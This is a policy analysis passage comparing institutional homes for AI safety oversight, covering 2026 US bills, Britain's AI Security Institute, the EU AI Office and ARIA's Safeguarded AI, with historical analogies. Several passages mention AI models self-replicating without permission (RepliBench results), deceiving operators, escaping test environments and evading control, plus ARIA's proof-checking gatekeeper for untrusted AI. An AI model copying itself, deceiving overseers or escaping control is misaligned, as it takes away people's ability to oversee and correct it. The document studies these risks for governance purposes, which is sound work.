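Funding was the difficult part. Congress had provided the center up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, and the bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called his bill's figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, which would have given the center somewhat more money than the British institute. He withdrew it, saying that nobody yet knew how much the center needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Brian Babin, the committee's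 chairman, supported a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift a limit on specialist hiring.

In 2003 the same committee accepted a concern about superhuman intelligence by voice vote but refused to reserve any money for it. The two cases are only partly similar. This time the chairman promised to work with the sponsors on the right figure. By August OpenAI, one of the companies the center would test, had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, much as businesses had backed toxicology research.

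The bill's wording continues the move away from "safety". In 2024 the committee approved an earlier bill for such a center, whose purpose, as Tech Policy Press summarized it, was American leadership in the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. The title of the U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) omits those words and refers only to leadership in research, development and evaluation. But Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, kept "safety" throughout the equivalent part of the U.S. Congress' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), which he drafted in April.

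| | Lieu's bill, April 2026 | Obernolte's bill, committee text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Center for AI Security and Innovation |
| Purpose mentions safety | Yes | No |
| Money authorized | $10 million for 2027 | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 |
| Research on risks "across several timescales" | Required | Not mentioned |
| Power to regulate | None | None |
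| Can governments use what companies share to regulate them? | No | No |
| Expires | After six years | After five years |

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) contains the full text the committee worked from. It lists seven threats to AI systems that the center should help counter, such as tampering with a model, stealing it, or "jailbreaking" it with prompts that get around its safeguards. Nearly all are things people do to a model, and none is clearly something a model might do by itself. The director may publish evaluations but doesn't have to, and needs a company's consent to make public any information the company has shared. The commerce secretary could hire at most 15 experts at special rates of pay.

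Several provisions point the other way. The center's director would have a seat in any White House process on AI policy and could send recommendations straight to the National Security Council. No ethicist in the genome project had comparable access. The center would have to tell Congress every year which new capabilities it expects AI systems to gain, so its work would not be limited to dangers already demonstrated. The text also lists interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, as a subject for standards. The commerce secretary could study whether to make the center a separate agency within the Commerce Department.

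One amendment directly addressed loss of control. In the House Science Committee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), George Whitesides, a California Democrat and the son of the chemist who rejected Drexler's assembler, proposed adding "autonomous artificial intelligence research and development" to the risks the center evaluates. The Safety Institute had tested models for a similar capability in 2024.

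The bill does not appear to have become law. It would give the center a secure legal basis and double its funding but explicitly ban it from regulating, making it a clear case of absorption without authority. Separate proposals in Congress would create a regulator for the most advanced systems.

### The British institute

Britain's AI Safety Institute grew out of a task force that the government set up in 2023 with £100 million. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also runs the government's plan to build data centers and spread AI through the economy. Like the much smaller American center, it is therefore part of an agency that promotes AI. The institute's budget was about £66 million in 2025, and the government later set aside up to £240 million for the following years. It also had priority access to Britain's public supercomputers and had hired many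 researchers from leading AI companies.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech, and he announced a new team on criminal misuse. The change came days after the United States and Britain had declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, and many people took it as a retreat.

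The institute's publications don't support that reading, at least on catastrophic risk. Before the renaming, it had released free software for testing models, and in 2024 it reported that the models it tested could complete short tasks by themselves but could not plan and carry out longer ones. It had also begun work on how a developer might argue convincingly that a system is safe. After the renaming, work on loss of control grew:

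- In April 2025 the institute published RepliBench, a set of 20 kinds of test for the skills a model would need to copy itself without permission, such as renting computers, obtaining money and getting hold of its own software. The best model passed more than half of the attempts on 15 of the 20, though it struggled with steps like passing a bank's identity checks.
- In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which gives grants for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The fund began with £15 million from governments, companies and charities, and had grown to about £27 million by early 2026.
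- In December 2025 it reported that the success rate of the best models on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent.

Such a test shows that a model has a skill, but not that it would use it. Still, nobody in the nanotechnology program had tested whether a machine could copy itself, whereas a government office was repeatedly testing this in AI models and publishing increasingly worrying results.

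Exclusion might describe what happened to bias, which Kyle ruled out of scope by definition, but absorption without authority better describes what happened to catastrophic harm. The companies give the institute access voluntarily. The Labour government promised in 2024 to put requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but has not introduced a bill. The institute does seem to influence what developers do, which counts against this label. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described fixing weaknesses in their safeguards that its staff found before a release. But the companies were glad to make those changes, much as the genome project was glad to recruit more DNA donors. There is no public case of the institute persuading a company to hold back a model it wanted to sell.

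### The European AI Office

The European Commission opened its AI Office in 2024 within the department responsible for digital policy. The Office has units for excellence in AI and robotics, innovation, and AI that benefits society, as well as units for safety and for enforcing the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI. It has a full dual mandate because it helps companies use EU-funded computing centers and also checks whether companies are obeying the law.

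Its powers concern general-purpose models, large systems that can do many different tasks. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin a year later. They allow it to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to restrict or withdraw one. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

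A code of practice from July 2025 explains the duties and names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security part, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance in some other way.

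None of the four outcomes fits the Office well. Loss of control is within its scope, has not been replaced with something milder, has legal force behind it, and has not moved elsewhere. The Atomic Energy Commission is a closer comparison. It also controlled a danger whose size it acknowledged, but its enthusiasm for the technology still undermined its judgment.

The Atomic Energy Commission regulated the same reactors it promoted, whereas the AI Office mostly promotes European companies, and most of the models above its threshold come from American and Chinese ones. Enforcement would therefore have little effect on the companies it promotes, with the French company Mistral the main exception. This makes the conflict between promotion and regulation inside the Office milder than its organization chart suggests. But it also exposes the Office to pressure from the American government, because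 the Trump administration treats European action against American technology companies as a trade dispute.

There are also signs of the older problem. The Commission's leaders have made competitiveness their main goal since late 2024. In November 2025 they proposed to delay the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit decisions, to reduce the burden on business. The proposal left the duties on general-purpose models largely alone and would have given the AI Office more enforcement work. The Act also has no equivalent of a reactor license, so a company can release a model without waiting for approval. The Office therefore has to act after release, which helps least with a runaway system.

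### Two programs that fund the research

In 2023 the US National Science Foundation opened a program called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with $20 million over two years. Half the money came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that has long worried about catastrophic AI risk. Applicants had to show, by mathematics or experiment, that a system would stay within stated safety limits, even in conditions absent from its training.

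The call for proposals had an unusual rule excluding research that made systems safer mainly by making them better at ordinary tasks. The rule was meant to prevent a common problem, in which money for safety ends up funding promotion of the technology. Almost any improvement in an AI system makes it somewhat more reliable, so almost any researcher can describe ordinary work as safety research. The agencies that counted projects on cleaning up pollution as research on nanotechnology's risks had no such rule.

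The Foundation announced the first awards, worth $10.9 million, in late 2023 and took a second round of proposals in January 2024. It does not appear to have opened a third. The government's share was roughly $5 million a year, less than 1 percent of the more than $700 million a year the Foundation was spending on AI. By comparison, the genome project had to set aside 5 percent for ethics.

The program could be described as absorption without authority, because the grantees had no say over the other 99 percent. They may not have needed any. They were doing technical research, and a good method for keeping a system within its limits can spread without an order because engineers find it useful. But the program also depended on a charity for half its money, which makes it hard to know whether the agency itself considered the danger important.

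Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a more ambitious program. The government created ARIA to fund risky projects with large possible gains, and initially gave it £800 million. ARIA put £59 million of that, about 7 percent, into Safeguarded AI, which David Dalrymple designed. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI and a prominent voice on its catastrophic risks, became the program's scientific director in 2024. The program is based on the view that very capable AI might be too dangerous to trust, and it funds research on how people could use it anyway.

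The plan was to put a "gatekeeper" between the AI and the world. For an electricity grid, engineers would first write a mathematical model of how the grid behaves, then a precise statement of what must never happen, such as a regional blackout. An untrusted AI would design a controller for the grid and supply a proof that the controller stays within those limits, at least with some stated probability. A simple, trusted program would check the proof, and the controller would run only if the proof passed. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so the checker can be much less capable than the AI.

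Critics doubt the first step, writing the model, more than the last. A proof applies only to the model of the grid, so if the model leaves something out, a system with a valid certificate can still cause a disaster. Engineers can probably model a grid well enough, but nobody knows how to do that for a whole society, which is what a general-purpose assistant acts on.

By the end of 2025 ARIA had dropped an £18 million project to develop specialized AI for writing the designs and proofs, because general models from the leading companies were improving so quickly that a separate effort looked unnecessary. It put more emphasis on the mathematical tools for writing models and checking proofs. That was probably sensible, but a program that began from distrust of the most advanced AI now expects to rely on it, with the proof checker as the safeguard.

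Safeguarded AI is absorption without authority in that ARIA has no power over anyone who builds or buys AI. Its funding and its openness about the danger make it a much better example than the others, and it comes closer than anything else in these agencies to the preparation Drexler asked for in 1986. Its weak point is adoption, because a grid operator can buy an AI controller without a proof if that one is cheaper or better.

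## Where AI safety could be placed, and what each choice risks

ARIA can pay researchers to find a safer way to run a power grid, but it cannot make a grid operator use it. A government that wants to do more than fund research has to decide whether to put an AI safety office in a promotion or standards agency, a larger ministry that gives the office its own law and budget, an independent regulator, or a security agency.

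Wherever it is placed, an AI safety office needs access to models, preferably before release, and staff who know how to test them. Developers have to trust it enough to be candid. It also has to be free to publish bad news and able to outlast the government that set it up. Meeting one of these needs often makes it harder to meet another.

### A promotion or standards agency

The main argument for keeping AI safety at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is that companies trust it. They let its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test unreleased models because CAISI cannot fine them or delay their releases, and five large developers have signed agreements. NIST's staff are skilled at measurement, though federal pay makes it hard to hire AI specialists. CAISI has also held up better than its critics expected through a change of president, two new names and the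 loss of several directors, probably in part because closing an office without power would achieve little.

But this access may last only as long as the findings do companies little harm. A developer will welcome a report of a weakness it can fix in a week, but it would have good reason to end a voluntary agreement after a report that its best model was too dangerous to sell. Nobody knows how a developer would react, because no such report has become public. The center's freedom to publish is also weak, since the administration reportedly told it in June 2026 to stop issuing reports on leading models.

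### A ministry, with a law of its own

A statute can replace voluntary access with a legal right of access, and it can also provide money. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte circulated a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to a fact sheet from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), it would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, which the sponsors said was then receiving $15 million, and let the center pay experts above the normal federal scale. Developers would no longer be dealing with an office that has no power over them, but they would gain predictable rules and a right of appeal. A future secretary could not close the office without Congress, though a hostile one could still neglect it.

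If AI safety were placed in the Commerce Department, the weak point would be the secretary, whose department exists by law to "foster, promote, and develop" American commerce. A secretary who halted a leading AI model would be holding back one of the country's most valuable products, and would probably face pressure from the president the same day.

Aviation shows the strengths and limits of using a statute to protect safety inside a ministry. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Transportation Department, had a duty to promote flying as well as keep it safe until 1996, when Congress removed the promotional duty after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida and killed all 110 people aboard. The agency can ground any aircraft, and American air travel has become extremely safe. Yet the FAA still didn't have enough engineers to check Boeing's work on the 737 MAX itself, and it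 let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification. Two of these planes crashed abroad in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and the United States grounded the model only after most other countries had.

### An independent regulator

An AI commission modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could demand access, refuse a license and publish its reasons. Its members would serve fixed, staggered terms. If fees from the companies it regulated covered most of its budget, as they do for the NRC, an unfriendly appropriations committee would have less power over it.

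The most likely weakness of a new AI commission is that it would know too little about AI. The NRC began with experienced reactor staff from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), but an AI commission would have to recruit against companies that pay far more. Developers would tell it little beyond what the law required. Its rules would also take a year or more to write, while leading models change every few months. Once it was running, it would face the pull toward caution that the NRC's critics describe.

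The NRC's independence has also protected it less than intended. President Trump dismissed one commissioner in 2025, and Congress and the White House both rewrote the agency's mission. But the NRC's structure made the pressure easier to see, because the agency had to publish its proposed rules and a Senate committee could count the changes. By contrast, the public learned of the instruction to CAISI from a press report.

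### A security agency

The National Security Agency (NSA) has lasted since 1952 under presidents of both parties. It has cleared staff, powerful computers and secret knowledge of how attackers work, and companies can tell it things they would never put on a standards agency's network. These advantages may be decisive for some dangers. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a Senate aide says that testing a model's ability to design a biological or nuclear weapon might need national security expertise, but that outside testers might be better placed to study whether AI agents deceive their operators and escape from test environments.

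People often object that outsiders could not check a security agency's classified tests. A less common objection is that security agencies are also potential users of the technology they would test. The NSA has a dual mandate to protect American computers and break into foreign ones. According to press reports, it exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for about five years and warned the company only after learning that someone had stolen its hacking tool. Hackers published the tool in April 2017, and within weeks the WannaCry attackers had used it to lock more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. Officials who find that a new model is unusually good at hacking may similarly want to keep that ability for themselves.

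The Energy Department combines features of these placements. A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would have had the department evaluate advanced AI. The department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and some of the world's fastest computers, so it would start with staff and the means to keep secrets. But it inherited the AEC's promotional work, and it now promotes AI for scientific research.

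### What the 2026 proposals would do

Members of Congress have mostly chosen to place AI safety in the Commerce Department. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each put a new regulator there and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has instead published principles built around NIST, which is also part of the department.

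| Proposal | Who sets the rules | Who tests models | What the government could stop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | An under secretary whom the commerce secretary appoints | Licensed private verifiers | Development, release or internal use, for up to 45 or 90 days at a time | In committee since July 23 |
| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision | A new regulator in Commerce, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent verifiers | Dangerous models | Published without Obernolte's support |
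| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in Commerce | Independent verifiers | Any release that lacks approval | Introduced December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | CAISI, with government-set standards | Government evaluators inside the companies | Release of unacceptably dangerous models, and growth in capabilities beyond set limits | Discussion draft |
| Cantwell's framework | NIST | Government and outside testers, with independent audits | Release before a successful audit, by means not yet decided | Principles only |

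None of these is law. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed by early January will expire with this Congress and would have to be reintroduced.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act is the most fully worked out. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the European threshold. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the commerce secretary appoint the under secretary for AI security and does not mention Senate confirmation or a fixed term, so the regulator would owe the job to the head of the department that promotes AI.

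According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), that department head could also suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", but would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer challenged it. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds, so the security agencies could not act if the secretary hesitated. The summary describes nine sections, none of which provides any money.

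The bill gives the under secretary no duty to promote AI, but its safety standard does count AI's benefits. Verifiers would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $50 billion and had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths. At $13 million a life, roughly the figure the Transportation Department uses, that comes to $13 billion, so the model would pass. Weighing risks against benefits is less reliable here than in regulating car brakes, because the developer can document the benefits but nobody can say with much confidence whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. At 1 in 100, the model would fail.

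The verifier requirement would also miss a lab that built a very capable model before it earned much revenue. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a verifier. The under secretary could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, even though better methods keep letting smaller training runs produce more capable models.

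The verifiers themselves are more promising. Each would have to show its independence from the industry, and would risk its license if it approved a model that turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had flagged the problem. It would also have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours. These provisions give a verifier reasons to be strict that Boeing's employees lacked. But the developer would still choose and hire it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on an earlier blueprint, suggested that the government could do the assessments faster and more independently itself, since there are only about five frontier labs. It also warned that a release requirement would be effective only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

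The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced according to Targeted News Service, would require advance approval for a release. Of the three bills, it comes closest to putting the Commerce Department in the AEC's position, deciding whether to license a technology that the department wants to succeed. Hashim and colleagues thought the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Trump's June order on advanced AI ruled out any mandatory license, but by December a White House body called the SI Force was giving developers a deadline to hire outside safety auditors.

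The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy outlined it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Its evaluators would work inside the companies, much as the NRC stations inspectors at every nuclear plant. The NRC reassigns its inspectors after some years so that they don't grow too close to plant staff, and an AI inspectorate would need a similar rule.

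CAISI could also require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep people in charge of AI research. This is a mild form of what Bill Joy asked for in 2000, and the power would go to an office whose present mission is to be the industry's main contact in government. The secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem, though an office of CAISI's size probably could not be ready much sooner.

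Cantwell's October framework would have NIST write binding standards instead of voluntary ones. Earlier in 2026 she had co-sponsored a bill under which NIST's AI center would develop only voluntary testing standards. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) lists loss of human control and agents that escape secure testing among the risks the new standards must address. Her staff had not decided who would punish violations. NIST gained access because it was harmless, which would no longer be true if it punished violations.

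The federal proposals also differ on whether to override state AI laws. The June draft would have suspended some of these laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. A September Senate draft would override state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The three newer House and Senate bills would leave stronger state laws in place.

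Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law is worth having only if it replaces a costly and confusing patchwork of state laws. The objection to a patchwork is fair, because a developer cannot easily release a different model in each state. But the case for overriding state laws depends on whom the federal regulator answers to. If that is a secretary whose job is to promote the industry, state officials are among the few people with legal power over AI who don't answer to the secretary. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged that its sweeping override of state laws would make it do more harm than good.

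### How far the comparison with nanotechnology holds

The NNI's history is an imperfect guide to where AI safety should be placed. Drexler's assembler existed only as calculations, while companies already sell frontier AI models. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups cited incidents over the summer in which AI models had escaped human oversight. AI's critics are far better placed than Drexler was because officials can hardly define such events out of the field. The FRONTIER Act counts a model "evading control" among its catastrophic risks.

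Wide use of AI may make it easier for work on present harms to replace work on catastrophic risk. AI already causes harms that are urgent and easy to count, and an office with a small staff will tend to work on those. Cantwell's framework includes children's use of AI and worker training alongside loss of control. All of them deserve attention, but a count of complaints from parents will look more solid than an estimate of the chance that a future model resists its operators.

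The second difference is that the warnings now come from the makers themselves, not only from outsiders and novelists. The NanoBusiness Alliance had lobbied to drop a study of molecular manufacturing, whereas Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, was glad that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". But a company can accept that a danger exists without accepting a particular power to control it. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic later said it would rewrite part of the draft. What a company will give up is a better test than what it says, because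 the House committee showed in 2003 how easy it is to accept a concern without paying for it.

The biggest difference between AI and these earlier technologies is who funds the research. The NNI's agencies paid for much of the research they coordinated, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) controlled gene splicing by threatening to withdraw grants. Private investors pay for frontier AI. A single developer in the FRONTIER Act's top tier has spent at least $10 billion in three years, more than the whole NNI would spend in four years at its 2024 rate. An AI safety office therefore can't rely on NIH's method and has to get its power from a law that binds companies directly.

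The private money also changes the meaning of "promotion", because a commerce secretary can want AI to succeed without funding it. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte saying that the FRONTIER Act would ensure that the United States "remains the global leader in AI". The sponsors of a safety bill felt they had to promise that, and a regulator will feel the same pressure even if its statute contains no dual mandate.

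### Safeguards that leave the office where it is

Congress could also leave the office where it is and protect its work there. It has tried several ways of doing so elsewhere.

A **reserved share of the budget** sustained ethics research at the genome institute for more than thirty years. Five percent of the roughly $700 million a year that the National Science Foundation was spending on AI would be $35 million, about seven times the government's share of its safety program. A reserved share protects money from a hostile director but not from relabeling, as happened with the NNI's risk figures, so it needs a strict definition of what counts and somebody outside the agency to check it. It also cannot cover private research.

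A **duty to publish** can work even if the agency can't forbid anything. After a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked gas that killed thousands of people in 1984, Congress required American factories to report their releases of certain toxic chemicals each year. The government published the figures by company and site, so neighbors and newspapers could compare plants. Reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999, although part of the drop came from new ways of estimating them. AI incident reports could work similarly if the public sees them. Under the July FRONTIER Act, developers would publish redacted audits but send their incident reports to the under secretary.

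Congress has also used **fixed terms**, with mixed results. Since the 1990s the head of the FAA has had a five-year term, meant to extend past a presidential election. Three of the first six administrators under the rule completed their terms. Michael Whitaker, whom the Senate confirmed 98 to 0 in 2023, left on the day Trump returned to office. Elon Musk, whose rocket company the FAA had proposed to fine, had publicly called for him to resign. A fixed term is somewhat useful because it makes clear when an official leaves early, but it cannot keep someone in office whom the president does not want.

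**Outside review with a required reply** has perhaps the most relevant history, because it was applied to the part of the AEC's work where Congress never separated safety oversight from operations. After 1974 the Energy Department still policed safety at its own nuclear weapons plants. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose experts can inspect the plants and make recommendations but cannot order changes. The energy secretary must publicly accept or reject each recommendation, normally within 45 days. The Board has made about sixty, and secretaries have accepted nearly all of them, though some repairs took more than a decade.

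A required reply takes little effort, and it forces a named official either to act or to explain a refusal in writing. The arrangement depends on the Board's access to information. In 2018 the department issued an order that restricted what its staff and contractors could share with the Board, and Congress had to pass a law to restore the Board's access. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would have to warn the secretary within 72 hours, but the sponsors' summary mentions no duty on the secretary to reply. Adding a required reply, with a deadline in days, would be a small change to the bill.

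### The Office of Technology Assessment

Anyone who proposes an independent expert body for AI has to explain why it would not end like the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Congress created the OTA in 1972 to advise it on new technologies. Its board had six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, and its director served a six-year term. The OTA did not promote or regulate technology. It published about 750 reports in the 23 years before it closed, including the 1992 report on cystic fibrosis testing.

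The Office of Technology Assessment took catastrophes seriously. In 1984 it published a study by the physicist Ashton Carter concluding that a near-perfect defense against nuclear missiles was too remote a prospect to guide national policy. The Defense Department, then promoting such a defense under President Reagan, asked the office to withdraw the paper, and the office refused. In 1993 the office estimated that 100 kilograms of anthrax spores, released over Washington on a calm, clear night, could kill between one and three million people.

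The Republicans who took control of Congress in 1995 had promised to cut spending, starting with Congress's own budget. Some of them thought the Office of Technology Assessment leaned toward the Democrats. Others complained, with some justification, that its reports often took a year and a half or more and arrived after the vote. The House voted that summer to keep a smaller version of the office, but the final budget did not fund it. The office closed at the end of September 1995, which saved about $22 million a year.

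The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had nearly every protection that people now recommend for an AI body, including a balanced board, a fixed term and freedom to publish, but nobody needed its permission to do anything. Congress stopped funding it without repealing the law that created it. A company cannot run a reactor without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), so even an industry that resents the NRC wants it to stay open and process applications. An AI office that only evaluates and advises is in the same position as the OTA. CAISI's annual budget is $10 million to $15 million, depending on the estimate, which is less than the OTA's was in 1995.
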